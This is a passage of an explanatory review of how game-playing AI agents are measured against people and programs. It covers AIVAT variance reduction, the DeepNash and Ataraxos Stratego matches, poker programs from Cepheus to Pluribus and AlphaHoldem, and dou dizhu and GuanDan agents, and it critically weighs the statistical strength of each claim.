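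An earlier method called MIVAT makes these corrections only for the cards. AIVAT also makes them for the agent's own random choices, such as whether to bluff, and averages over the hands the agent could have held. In Kuhn's three-card game, for example, a first player who bluffs correctly bets the King three times as often as the Jack. If the opponent calls with the Queen, the bettor wins two chips with the King and loses two with the Jack. The opponent can't see the bettor's card and would have called either way, so AIVAT starts from the average, ¾ × 2 − ¼ × 2, a win of one chip. This requires the agent's exact probabilities, which a person can't supply but a program can.

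Burch and colleagues compared the methods on the same million hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em. The values in the last column come from applying the formula above to their measurements.

| Method | Standard deviation (chips per hand, big blind = 2) | Hands needed to detect an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 26.0 | 259,000 |
| MIVAT | 21.3 | 174,000 |
| MIVAT plus averaging over possible hands | 16.1 | 99,000 |
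| AIVAT | 8.1 | 25,000 |

AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 69% and the variance, which is its square, by about 90%, so a match needs only a tenth as many hands. Better value estimates help further. In *DeepStack*'s games against professionals, AIVAT used the program's own estimates and reduced the standard deviation by 85%, which cuts the number of hands by a factor of about 44. It hardly changed the measured win rate, but raised it from just over four standard errors above zero to more than 20. (The standard error is the typical size of the error that luck leaves in an average.)

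The correction can also turn a loss into a win. Over 10,000 hands against professionals, Pluribus lost 7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.8. After correction with AIVAT, the result was a win of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. The raw figure is so uncertain that a reversal of this size isn't suspicious, but the conclusion that Pluribus played better than its opponents in that experiment depends on the correction.

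Researchers should therefore not tailor the value estimates to the result. To show the danger, Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, fitted the estimates to the Pluribus hands themselves. They "proved" that each of the 14 players, including Pluribus, had won, and then that each had lost, with p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰ in every case. They advise fixing the estimates before seeing any of the hands. They know of no published match that broke this rule and say that the original Pluribus analysis was correct.

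Outsiders can't easily repeat such an analysis, because the public records don't include Pluribus's probabilities. Kim and Sandholm could therefore correct only for the cards. By giving less weight to hands with uncertain value estimates, they reduced the number of hands needed by about 27% compared with counting chips. The reduction was 43% compared with an unweighted version of their method, but that version did worse than counting chips.

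### What makes a human test fair

Good statistics can show that an agent was better than the people it played, but not that those people were strong players or doing their best. Sokota and colleagues' match against Niemeijer is a useful model. Niemeijer has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings, so his strength is well established. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, which gave him a reason to try hard in every game.

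The researchers told Ataraxos's human opponent that it would not adapt to his play, so he knew he could keep exploiting any weakness he found. Otherwise he might have abandoned a trick after one success, expecting the program to learn from it. The 20 games took place over three weeks, which gave him time to rest and prepare. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, thought Ataraxos was at a large disadvantage because only its opponent could adapt. Winning under these conditions is a harder test for an agent than beating strangers who each play it once.

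Finally, the match should use the full game under normal conditions. Niemeijer played by the usual online rules, with the standard clock. By contrast, Goadrich and colleagues' test set leaves out the exchange of cards before play in hearts, and most of its games last a single round. They did this to simplify the games for programs, but a win at simplified hearts would not show that an agent can beat people at the full game.

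### DeepNash against human players

DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program, shows how much these conditions matter. In April 2022, it played people on Gravon, an online games site, and won 42 of the 50 games that its developers counted. In DeepMind's announcement, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (2022), Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues call the opponents "top expert human players" and write that DeepNash learned to play at human expert level and earned an all-time top-three ranking on the site. De Boer, who co-wrote the research paper and had played against the program, expected it to do very well if it could enter the human world championships.

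Sokota and colleagues, who built the rival program Ataraxos, say that most serious players had left Gravon by then, that its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people, and that DeepNash's opponents were far below the top human level. These opponents also didn't know that they were in an official test or playing a program, so they may not have tried their hardest and had no reason to look for weaknesses typical of programs. They didn't know that the program's strategy was fixed and that they could safely repeat a trick that had worked once.

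DeepNash later played visitors to the 2023 world championship in a demonstration. According to Sokota and colleagues, it won 19 of 28 games and lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Niemeijer.

The fall from 84% to 68% is weaker evidence than it looks because there were so few games. DeepNash's long-run win rate could be from about 71% to 92% on Gravon and from 49% to 82% at the championship. If DeepNash were equally likely to win in both settings, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The losses to top players are more informative because they bear directly on whether DeepNash could match the best.

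Sokota and colleagues have an interest in making DeepNash look weak, but they cite Gravon's own ranking and a Stratego news site for the main facts. They asked DeepMind for a match between their program and DeepNash, and DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works. On this evidence, DeepNash was good enough to beat most experienced players but not the best ones. DeepMind's figures may well be accurate, but a high win rate and ranking on a declining site don't establish that DeepNash played at the top human level.

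Ataraxos gave a similar demonstration at the 2025 championship and won 38 of 40 games. The two demonstrations had different opponents, so their results can't be compared exactly.

### Why beating other programs isn't enough

Before it met the best human players, DeepNash had won at least 97% of its games against the strongest existing Stratego programs. Ataraxos won 97% to 99% of its games against each of five programs from a public test set. Despite these similar results, DeepNash lost to Niemeijer, while Ataraxos beat him easily. Sokota and colleagues conclude that the public test set is useful only as a "sanity check".

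Random opponents are an even poorer test of strength. Goadrich and colleagues tested a program that uses determinised search against players who acted at random. The program did far better than the random players in rummy, but there was little difference in Go Fish and Crazy Eights. Beating random players may therefore take almost no skill in one game and be hard in another.

Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, examined the problem in gin rummy. Each player holds ten cards, and any that don't belong to a set or run are called deadwood. A player can end the hand by "knocking" when their deadwood is worth ten points or less, or wait for "gin", a hand with no deadwood, which earns a bonus.

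The researchers trained small neural networks using a mixture of random opponents, older saved versions and self-play. These agents won over 99% of their games against random play. They also tied on average with copies of themselves, as an agent of any strength would. To get a more useful measure, the researchers wrote a fixed program that the agents never trained against. It finds the arrangement with the least deadwood, discards whatever leaves the least, and knocks as soon as it can. It doesn't estimate the opponent's hand.

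This simple, fixed program beat every trained agent. The best agent won 34.2% of 2,000 games against it, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. This figure is slightly inflated because the researchers used results against the same program to choose which saved version of the agent to keep. The program won 99.5% of its games against random play, hardly more than the agents did, so testing against random opponents could not reveal the gap.

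Games between the agents could also be misleading, because two agents could look equally strong against each other but get different results against the fixed program. One agent won 50.5% of its games against the researchers' earlier self-play champion, but only 22.5% against the fixed program, compared with about 30% for the champion.

Kelidari and colleagues also tested what was limiting the agents. Larger networks made no clear difference. Showing an agent the opponent's cards didn't clearly help either, with a win rate of 24.7%, compared with 25.5% for agents trained in the same way without them. A determinised search reached only 26% with 120 simulated games per move, but 85% when it could see the real cards. Seeing the hidden cards clearly helps a program that can use that information, but the trained agents apparently couldn't use it.

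The fixed program allows a fair comparison between agents, but its own strength is uncertain. For Leduc poker, which is small enough to solve, the researchers used a nearly perfect strategy from CFR as the reference opponent. A simple self-play agent lost 0.085 chips per hand to it on average, compared with about 0.78 for random play. No such reference exists for gin rummy. The researchers released a version that people can play against, but they report no human results, so the study doesn't show whether even the fixed program would beat a good human player.

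## Do the agents beat poker professionals?

A program trained mainly by self-play beat four leading specialists at heads-up no-limit hold'em over 120,000 hands, by a margin too large to attribute to luck. The evidence for six-player hold'em also suggests that agents beat professionals, but there is much less of it. There seems to be no published match against top professionals in Omaha or in tournaments.

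The table lists the main no-limit matches in order, with results in big blinds per 100 hands from the program's side.

| Program | Format | Opponents | Hands | Result | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico | Heads-up | 4 specialists | 80,000 | −9.2 | about 9 |
| DeepStack | Heads-up | 33 professionals | 44,852 | +48.6 | 4.0 |
| Libratus | Heads-up | 4 specialists | 120,000 | +14.7 | about 8 |
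| Pluribus | One program, five people | 13 professionals | 10,000 | +4.8 | 4.9 |
| Pluribus | Five copies, one person | 2 professionals | 10,000 | +3.3 | 2.9 |
| AlphaHoldem | Heads-up | 4 professionals | 10,000 | +1.0 | 6.5 |

The margins for DeepStack and AlphaHoldem come from their papers. The others are estimates based on the usual spread of heads-up results for Claudico, a published p-value for Libratus and published standard errors for Pluribus. The DeepStack and Pluribus results include AIVAT's correction for luck. The table is not a ranking, because the programs faced very different opponents.

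### Cepheus and limit hold'em

Programs first reached professional level at heads-up limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet. According to *DeepStack*, the program Polaris beat a team of professionals at this game in 2008. In January 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta presented Cepheus, whose strategy was so close to an equilibrium that they called the game "essentially" solved. They computed the strategy with CFR+, a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimisation.

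A perfect opponent could win only 0.000986 big blinds per hand from Cepheus on average, or about 0.1 per 100 hands. If results vary by 5 big blinds per hand, that opponent would need about 100 million hands for an even chance of proving it was ahead. At 200 hands an hour and 12 hours a day, this would take more than a century. Even without a match against professionals, we therefore know that nobody can beat Cepheus by a noticeable amount.

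### Abstraction and Claudico's defeat

No-limit hold'em is too big to solve this way. In the version researchers use, each player starts every hand with 20,000 chips and can bet almost any whole number of them, so the game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University, point out that a program couldn't go through the entire game even once.

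Programs can instead solve a smaller game that treats similar situations as the same, which is called abstraction. One form groups similar hands. A king-high flush, for example, plays much like a queen-high flush. When Libratus prepared its strategy, it sorted the 2.4 billion possible card combinations on the last betting round into 1.25 million groups. Another form keeps only a few bet sizes, mostly simple fractions and multiples of the pot. When an opponent bets some other amount, the program rounds it to one of those sizes.

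Rounding 101 chips to 100 does little harm, but rounding by much more loses the program money. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips on the last betting round and the opponent bluffs with a bet of 150. The bluff risks 150 chips to win 100, so it breaks even if the program calls 40% of the time. A program whose strategy covers only bets of 100 and 200 might round up to 200. It would then call only a third of the time, and each bluff would earn the opponent about 17 chips on average. If it rounded down to 100, it would call half the time, and the opponent could gain by making this bet only with strong hands.

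Claudico, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program that relied on abstraction, played four opponents at a Pittsburgh casino in spring 2015. They were Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, then the world's top-ranked heads-up player. To reduce luck, two of them played each deal in separate rooms with the hands swapped. Claudico finished 732,713 chips behind, with a big blind of 100 chips. Li won 529,000 chips from it, Polk 213,000 and Kim 70,000, while Les lost 80,000.

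According to *DeepStack*, programs like Claudico reduce more than 10¹⁶⁰ situations to about 10¹⁴, and the lost information probably kept them behind human experts. Tests of similar programs support this, since a simple counter-strategy won more from them than it could have won from a player who always folds. Claudico's bet sizes also looked strange to the professionals. It sometimes bet a tenth of the pot, and Polk recalled a bet of $19,000 into a pot of $700. Huge bets probably weren't the main problem, though, because Libratus made them too, and professionals later adopted some of them.

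### Solving the rest of the hand during play

A program can recover much of the lost detail during the game. By the third betting round, most of the possible bets and shared cards are no longer relevant. The program can then solve what remains, called a subgame, while treating each hand separately. Chess programs also consider only what can still happen, but with hidden cards this can lead to serious mistakes.

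*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a coin game to explain the problem. Alice sees how the coin lands and can either sell it or play on. Selling it earns her 50 cents if it landed heads and costs her 50 cents if it landed tails. If she plays on, Bob guesses how it landed. She loses a dollar if he is right and wins a dollar if he is wrong.

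Bob should guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. If Alice plays on, she then earns 50 cents on average with heads and loses 50 cents on average with tails, the same as if she had sold. If the sale prices were swapped, Bob should guess heads 75% of the time. The guessing game is the same in both cases, but Bob's best strategy depends on what Alice could have got by selling. In poker, the best response to a large bet likewise depends on what the opponent could have earned by doing something else.

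The simplest form of subgame solving assumes that the opponent has followed the program's own precomputed strategy so far. If Alice plays on more often with heads than with tails in that strategy, the program calculates that heads is more likely and always guesses heads. Alice can then sell whenever the coin lands heads and play on whenever it lands tails, for an average profit of 75 cents. Brown and Sandholm therefore call this method unsafe.

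Safe solving gives the opponent an extra choice at the start of the subgame. With each possible hand, the opponent can either enter the subgame or take the amount that hand would have earned against the precomputed strategy. The program looks for a strategy that makes entering no more profitable than taking this amount, whatever the opponent holds. In its original form, the method guarantees that the new strategy is no easier to exploit than the precomputed one.

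In small versions of poker, Brown and Sandholm found that solving the last betting round safely reduced exploitability by more than three quarters in every game. Unsafe solving reduced it even more in one game but increased it almost tenfold in another.

### DeepStack against 33 professionals

DeepStack, a program by researchers in Alberta and Prague, solves a new subgame before each decision. To do this, it tracks the probability that it would have reached the current point with each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands. It also stores an estimate of how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand.

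For example, a program might raise with every pair of aces and with a quarter of its hands that contain a seven and a two of different suits. It can hold the aces in 6 ways and the seven and two in 12 ways, so the weak hand is twice as likely before the raise. After the raise, 3 of the 12 weak combinations remain on average, so the aces are twice as likely. The program needs these probabilities to know what its raise has revealed, whatever it holds.

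On the first two betting rounds, DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the current round. Neural networks then estimate how much each hand is worth from that point. Researchers trained the networks on millions of random poker situations solved by computer, without using human games. By considering only a few bet sizes, DeepStack reduces each problem to about ten million decision points, which one graphics card can solve in under five seconds.

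DeepStack played online against 33 self-described professionals from 17 countries in November and December 2016. The International Federation of Poker helped recruit the players. DeepStack won an average of 48.6 big blinds per 100 hands, which is almost ten times what professionals consider a sizable edge and too much to be explained by luck.

But the opponents weren't all elite. Of the 11 people who completed the requested 3,000 hands, two lost about 101 big blinds per 100 hands, more than the 75 they would have lost by folding every hand. Martin Sturc did best, losing 7.0 with a margin of error of 11.9, so he may have been as good as DeepStack. The next five lost between 12.6 and 21.2.

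The players also had limited incentive to try hard. Only the top three finishers won prizes, of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars, and 23 of the 33 players finished late or not at all. Brown and Sandholm, who were developing a rival program, say that DeepStack's opponents weren't heads-up specialists. DeepStack was clearly better than this group as a whole, but the match didn't show that it could beat the best players.

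### Libratus against four specialists

In January 2017, Libratus faced a much harder test against four heads-up specialists: Dong Kim and Jason Les, who had played Claudico, and Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay. They played for 20 days and shared $200,000, most of which depended on their results. As in the Claudico match, players in separate rooms played the same deals with the cards reversed.

Libratus won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, about three times the edge that professionals consider sizable. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. Libratus also finished ahead of each player, although Kim lost only 85,649 chips. If he played a quarter of the hands, he lost about 2.9 big blinds per 100, which could easily be luck. The result against the team is good evidence that Libratus was superhuman at heads-up no-limit hold'em.

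Libratus used a precomputed strategy for most decisions in the first two betting rounds. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains that Libratus's subgames always ran to the end of the hand, so solving them early on took too much computation. From the third round onwards, Libratus solved the rest of the hand in detail. If an opponent then bet an unfamiliar amount, it solved a new subgame with that exact bet instead of rounding it. In tests on smaller games, this reduced exploitability to less than a tenth of what rounding produced.

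On the first two rounds, Libratus still usually rounded unfamiliar bets, so the professionals could look for gaps between the sizes in its strategy. Each night, it selected opening-round bets that they had used often that day and that were far from any of those sizes, then computed responses to them. By morning, it could add the responses that were ready, so a gap the professionals found one day might be closed the next.

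Most of these repairs used the same equilibrium methods as the original strategy, and none relied on predicting how a particular opponent would play, so they should also work against other opponents. Although people's bets showed Libratus where to improve, and the bet sizes earlier programs used most influenced its original choices, it learned how to play through simulated games against itself.

Libratus's tests against Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 computer poker competition, suggest that solving subgames during play was essential. Libratus's precomputed strategy alone lost by 0.8 ± 1.5 big blinds per 100 hands. With subgame solving, it won by 6.3 ± 2.8.

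### Why more cards and players cost so much

Methods that track every possible hand work well in hold'em because there are only 1,326 possible hands. In Omaha, each player gets four private cards, and *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023) notes that this increases both the range of possible holdings and the size of the game. Omaha has 270,725 possible hands, about 200 times as many. The number of ways to pair one player's hand with another's rises from about 1.8 million to 73 billion, including pairs that share a card.

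A bridge player can hold any of 635 billion hands. A list with one four-byte number per hand would take up 2.5 terabytes, and a program like DeepStack repeats its calculations at least a thousand times for a new decision. Ataraxos avoids such lists by using a belief network to sample a limited number of likely possibilities.

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, explain that the size of a subgame grows exponentially with the number of players. Solving to the end of the hand, as Libratus did, quickly becomes impractical as players are added. DeepStack's approach also needs more computation, because its networks would have to learn the value of each hand for many more combinations of beliefs about the players' cards.

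Pluribus makes six-player hold'em manageable by looking only a short way ahead. If it assumed one fixed way of playing after that point, it could choose a strategy that opponents can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always throwing rock seems harmless against an opponent who always chooses evenly among the three options, but it loses every time if the opponent switches to paper.

The search therefore lets each player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. One is Pluribus's precomputed strategy, and the other three are versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. A predictable plan then does badly because opponents can pick the strategy that does best against it. Brown and Sandholm estimate that searching a limited distance ahead reduced the computation and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

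Computing Pluribus's initial strategy took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices. During play, Pluribus ran on two ordinary processors and no graphics cards.

### Pluribus at a table of six

Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, tested Pluribus in two experiments. In one, a single copy played against five professionals at a time, chosen from a group of 13 who had each won at least $1 million. The professionals earned between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand depending on their results. In the other, Chris Ferguson, who won the main event of the World Series of Poker in 2000, and Darren Elias, an elite player in this form of poker, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus.

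Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands in the first experiment, which would be an excellent long-run result at a six-player table. But the 95% margin of error is 4.9, so the interval just includes zero. Brown and Sandholm report a significant result, with a p-value of 0.028, because they used a one-tailed test, which considers only whether Pluribus was better. A two-tailed test, which also allows for it being worse, gives about 0.056.

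A few hands could noticeably change the result. The professionals accidentally played 13 extra hands, which the researchers left out. Including them would have raised Pluribus's result from 4.8 to 5.1.

The match against five copies gives somewhat stronger evidence. The two professionals lost an average of 3.3 big blinds per 100 hands, and even a two-tailed test gives a p-value of about 0.03. Elias lost 4.0 and Ferguson 2.5, though Ferguson's result alone could be due to chance. The copies couldn't team up on purpose because they didn't know who their opponents were.

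In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Noam Brown calls the result "a superhuman performance". The article notes that Pluribus won at a lower rate than Libratus or DeepStack, but win rates from six-player and heads-up games aren't directly comparable. *SpinGPT* (2025) reports that one top professional finished roughly even with Pluribus. However, individual results from the 13-player experiment are weak evidence because the full AIVAT correction doesn't work for the human players.

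The small sample matters more because Pluribus has no equilibrium guarantee at a table of six, so a different mix of opponents might do much better against it. Brown and Sandholm take its steady results over 12 days as a sign that the professionals didn't find a weakness. But the 13 professionals shared five seats, so each played only about 3,800 hands on average, compared with roughly 30,000 for each of Libratus's opponents.

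The two experiments together make it likely that Pluribus was better than the professionals it played. It is reasonable to say that Pluribus was reliably better than the best six-player professionals, but this is less certain than the same claim about Libratus and the best heads-up professionals.

Pluribus also provided an independent check on professional habits. During self-play, it tried "limping" (entering a hand by just matching the big blind) but gave it up except when it had already paid half the big blind. Most professionals also avoid limping. Many players consider it a mistake to open a betting round with a bet after only calling in the previous round, but Pluribus did this much more often than professionals do.

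### AlphaHoldem and play without search

AlphaHoldem chooses its actions with a neural network alone. In *AlphaHoldem*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues trained it by self-play with a modified form of PPO. It played against the strongest of its earlier versions, which gave it more varied practice than playing only against its latest copy. Training took three days on one server with eight graphics cards, and each decision takes about three milliseconds.

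AlphaHoldem's match against professionals doesn't support the paper's description of it as superhuman. Four professionals each played about 2,500 hands against it. AlphaHoldem won by an average of 1.0 big blind per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 6.5, so its true result could be anything from a sizable loss to a large win. Two of the professionals had reached the top ten of continental tournaments, which doesn't establish that they were among the best heads-up players.

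Even the margin of error of 6.5 may be too small. Zhao and colleagues don't describe any correction for luck, and without one, the usual spread of results would give a margin of about 25 after 10,000 hands.

Matches against other programs are clearer evidence that AlphaHoldem plays well. It won 11.2 big blinds per 100 hands from Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, held in 2018. It also finished 1.7 ahead of the researchers' own reconstruction of DeepStack, which is effectively a tie because the margin of error was 2.2.

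### Where poker stands in 2026

Recent research has produced programs that are stronger or need less computation, but few new tests against people. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes GTO Wizard AI, which combines self-play with solving during the game. In 2022, it beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. Provost and colleagues call GTO Wizard AI superhuman and the strongest no-limit hold'em agent, but they work for the company that sells it and report no match against professionals. The result makes superhuman play plausible, but it doesn't show how well the agent would do against people who could study it for weaknesses.

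*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a capable heads-up agent now needs little compute. Its self-play agent trained for about 63 hours on four consumer graphics cards and doesn't search during play. It beat the poker program Slumbot by 3.3 big blinds per 100 hands over a million hands, with a margin of error of 1.9.

Language models, which didn't learn poker by self-play, offer a comparison with agents that did. Provost and colleagues had several language models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, while the best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16. *PokerSkill* (2026) gives a language model hand-written poker knowledge and reports results within the range of those from programs that solve the game.

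In six-player hold'em, Pluribus still seems to be the only program with a published match against top professionals. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) includes six-player tests, but it tests language models. It also has eight models play 100 hands each against Slumbot, so few that luck alone could easily move a result by 250 big blinds.

Provost and colleagues say that their agent can handle multiplayer games, different stack sizes and tournaments, but their public test covers only heads-up hold'em. They plan to add games with more players and Omaha. They say human matches are rare because top professionals can earn a lot by playing elsewhere, so researchers have to pay them well, and because a convincing match can take weeks.

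The existing matches therefore don't settle whether agents can beat professionals at Omaha or in tournaments. Omaha has far more possible hands than hold'em, and in a tournament, chips don't all have the same monetary value. Suppose three players have equal stacks, the prizes are $50, $30 and $20, and each player's chance of winning matches their share of the chips. Each can expect $33.33. If two of them bet everything on a fair coin flip, the loser gets $20 and the winner can then expect $43.33, for an average of $31.67. The flip costs each of them $1.67 on average, and the player who stayed out gains $3.33.

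In Libratus's and Pluribus's matches, everyone started each hand with the same number of chips, and every chip had the same value, so the players never had to make this kind of decision or adjust as their stacks grew and shrank from hand to hand.

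## How strong are they at dou dizhu, GuanDan and Big 2?

Self-play agents for dou dizhu have improved steadily, and the newest one clearly beats the best earlier programs. There is much less evidence on how agents for these three shedding games compare with people. The reported human tests involved ten players of unstated skill for GuanDan and seven amateurs for Big 2. In dou dizhu, a 2019 program was claimed to match top players, and later programs have overtaken it.

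### Thousands of plays and a silent partner

In dou dizhu, a player can play single cards, pairs, triples, runs of five or more cards, and many larger combinations. A triple can carry a spare card, called a kicker. A "plane" is two or more consecutive triples, each of which can have its own kicker. In *ALPHADOU*, Lei and Lei (2024) count 21,822 planes with single-card kickers, almost four-fifths of the game's 27,472 possible plays.

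Players have to plan the whole hand, because a good play now can ruin the cards that remain. Suppose a player has 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7 and three Kings left. If they play the Kings with a 7 as the kicker, the other five cards form a run, and they can win on their next turn if nobody beats the Kings. The 3 seems the natural kicker because it is the weakest card, but playing it leaves 4, 5, 6 and a pair of 7s, which take four more plays. Poker programs can treat similar bets as the same, but here two plays that differ by one small card can lead to opposite results.

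The peasants also have to cooperate without talking. *DouZero* gives an example from an online game in which one peasant had a single card left. The other peasant, played by the agent, led a 3 so that its partner could beat the 3 and win. The agent rated this lead at 0.97 and leading a 4 at 0.81, where 1 is a certain win. The 4 probably scored lower because the partner's last card could itself have been a 4, which would not beat another 4.

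### What a point means in dou dizhu

In dou dizhu, three players bid one, two or three points to become the landlord, who receives three extra cards. The landlord wins or loses twice the bid, and each of the other two players, the peasants, wins or loses the bid itself. Four of a kind is a "bomb", which beats any ordinary play and doubles the stakes. If the winning bid is three and two bombs are played, the landlord wins or loses 24 points.

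Most research leaves out the bidding and uses a fixed stake. *DouZero* starts from one point and doubles it for each bomb, while Lei and Lei count two points for the landlord and one for each peasant. Under either scoring system, a lead of 0.2 points per game is small compared with the result of a single game, but it adds up to an extra point every five games.

When dou dizhu is played without bidding, the landlord often has a hand that no sensible player would bid on. When Lei and Lei's agent played the landlord against DouZero's peasants, it won 51% of games with random hands and 79% when bidding decided who became landlord. A program could do well in the usual tests and still be weak at bidding, which is an important part of the real game.

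### From DeltaDou to AlphaDou

DeltaDou, from 2019, combined self-play with search. It estimated the other players' cards from their plays and used its policy networks to simulate what they would do next. It also relied on human knowledge. Its networks began by imitating hand-written rules, and a separate network trained on such rules chose the kickers. Training took more than two months.

Zhang and colleagues call DeltaDou the first dou dizhu program to reach expert level, and *DouZero* describes it as on a par with top human players. Neither gives the number of games or identifies the human players, so the strength of this evidence is hard to judge.

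DouZero used deep Monte Carlo learning without search or human examples. It played 10,000 deals against DeltaDou, with each side taking both roles, and won 58.6% of the games. A version trained to maximise points instead of wins gained 0.258 points per game. In October 2020, DouZero ranked first among 344 programs on Botzone, an online platform for game-playing programs.

*DouZero* tests its agent against a network of the same design, trained on 226,230 games from the top league of a dou dizhu app to imitate the strong players there. The agent won 65.9% of its games against this network. The paper reports no match against people.

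DouZero's results against the imitator don't show that it would beat the people whose recorded games the imitator learned from. The imitator predicted their plays correctly 84% of the time, and a few bad choices among the rest could lose games that the original players would have won. DouZero's agreement with human plays rose for the first five days of training and then fell sharply, while its score against the imitator kept improving. The researchers suggest that it had found strategies that people miss. This is plausible, but DouZero may also have been exploiting mistakes that only the imitator makes.

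PerfectDou, from 2022, made training more efficient by giving one network everyone's cards. That network estimates how well each side is doing, which makes it easier to tell a bad play from bad luck. The policy network gets only what its player would see in a real game. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reports that PerfectDou beat DouZero by 0.141 points per game over 100,000 duplicate deals, after about a quarter as many training steps.

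Lei and Lei's agent AlphaDou learns to bid as well as play. It estimates both its chance of winning and its expected score. If bombs or bonuses can still change the stakes, it considers only plays whose expected score is within 5% of the highest, then picks the one most likely to win. With one weak hand, for example, it bids two points if it goes first and nothing if it goes second. If it goes last, it usually bids three, because the other players' low bids suggest that their cards are also poor.

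In 4,000 games with bidding, AlphaDou won 61.7% against DouZero. The same network bid for both sides, so this result measures how well AlphaDou plays after the auction. In separate tests, AlphaDou's bidding did better than a simpler method based on fixed thresholds.

Lei and Lei tested AlphaDou only against programs. They write that DouZero is still far behind human experts, but they also repeat the claim that DeltaDou matched top players. DouZero beat DeltaDou, so either one of these statements is wrong or results between programs poorly predict results against people. Lei and Lei report no human match that could settle the question.

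### Ataraxos against the earlier programs

The scores below, from Sokota and colleagues' duplicate-deal tests, are average points per game across both roles, with standard errors. Each score for the full version of Ataraxos comes from 10,000 deals, and each of the others comes from 100,000.

| Agent | Against PerfectDou | Against DouZero |
|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos | 0.199 ± 0.015 | 0.350 ± 0.016 |
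| Ataraxos without search | 0.152 ± 0.004 | 0.286 ± 0.004 |
| PerfectDou | – | 0.142 ± 0.004 |

These leads are far too large to be due to luck. The 95% interval for Ataraxos's lead over PerfectDou is about 0.17 to 0.23 points per game.

*GAE Falls Short* reports exactly the same scores for its agent as Sokota and colleagues report for Ataraxos without search. The two papers share authors, so they probably describe the same network and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The network has at most 35 options at each stage of building a play. Its training averages over the choices a player might make next, instead of relying on the one that came up, which removes some of the luck from each result. It overtook PerfectDou after about 40% as many training steps as PerfectDou had needed.

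With search, Ataraxos beat its own network playing without search by 0.107 ± 0.012 points per game. But search improved its score by only about 0.05 against PerfectDou and 0.06 against DouZero, probably because the search uses Ataraxos's own network to simulate every player, which is fully accurate only when the opponent is that network. People may play even less like the network, so search could help less against them too.

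Most of the progress since DouZero seems to have come from better play by the peasants. Against PerfectDou as landlord, DouZero's peasants gained 0.37 points per game and Ataraxos's peasants, playing without search, gained 0.81. Landlord play improved much less. Against PerfectDou's peasants, DouZero lost 0.66 points per game as landlord and Ataraxos without search lost 0.51. Lei and Lei saw a similar pattern in their own tests and suggest that the landlord's role is easier to learn because it doesn't involve cooperation.

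Sokota and colleagues also believe that search particularly helps the peasants coordinate. Search helped the peasants much more than the landlord in games against DouZero, but the two roles gained about equally against PerfectDou. The standard errors are large enough that luck could explain the difference.

All of these opponents were programs. The same general design beat the best human Stratego player, which makes it more likely that the dou dizhu agent is very strong. But DeepNash won almost all its games against other Stratego programs and still lost to the best human players. If DeltaDou did match top human players in 2019, Ataraxos is probably superhuman at the version of dou dizhu without bidding. That conclusion depends on a poorly documented comparison with humans and on the assumption that an advantage over programs would hold against people.

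### GuanDan

GuanDan has two partnerships and uses two full decks, with 27 cards per player. Two of the cards are wild, and suits matter because a run in one suit is especially powerful. A full game lasts several rounds, as each partnership tries to climb from level 2 to level ace. After most rounds, the losers must give their best cards to the winners.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *DanZero*, estimate that a GuanDan player can have around 10,000 legal plays on a single turn and makes over 100 decisions in a full game, compared with about ten in dou dizhu. They trained their agent, DanZero, by deep Monte Carlo self-play for 30 days, with hand-written rules for exchanging cards between rounds. They tested it against the top eight programs from a Chinese GuanDan competition, all based on hand-written rules. DanZero won every one of its 1,000 games against five of them and between 83%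 and 90% of its games against the other three.

DanZero also played just over 100 games against ten people and won 60%. With so few games, the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 70%, which could mean anything from an even match to a large advantage. The uncertainty is probably greater than that, because the interval treats the games as independent, and a few unusually weak or strong players could have shifted the average.

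Lu and colleagues conclude that DanZero reached "human-level performance", but they describe its opponents only as GuanDan players. They don't give ratings or titles, or say whether the human partners had played together before. The test shows that DanZero can compete with some people who know the game, but not that it plays at expert level.

Yanggong, Pan and Wang (2024), in *Mastering the Game of Guandan with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Regulating*, tried to improve cooperation. Their agent, GuanZero, receives extra signals about three kinds of play that experienced players use:

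- passing instead of beating a partner's cards
- leading a combination with more cards than an opponent has left
- leading a small combination that a partner with few cards might be able to beat

The signals show when one of these plays is available, but the agent learns from self-play when to use it. In one example, it passes despite holding several cards that could beat its partner's, because the partner has fewer cards left. The choice of signals comes from human experience, so GuanZero isn't a pure test of what self-play can discover.

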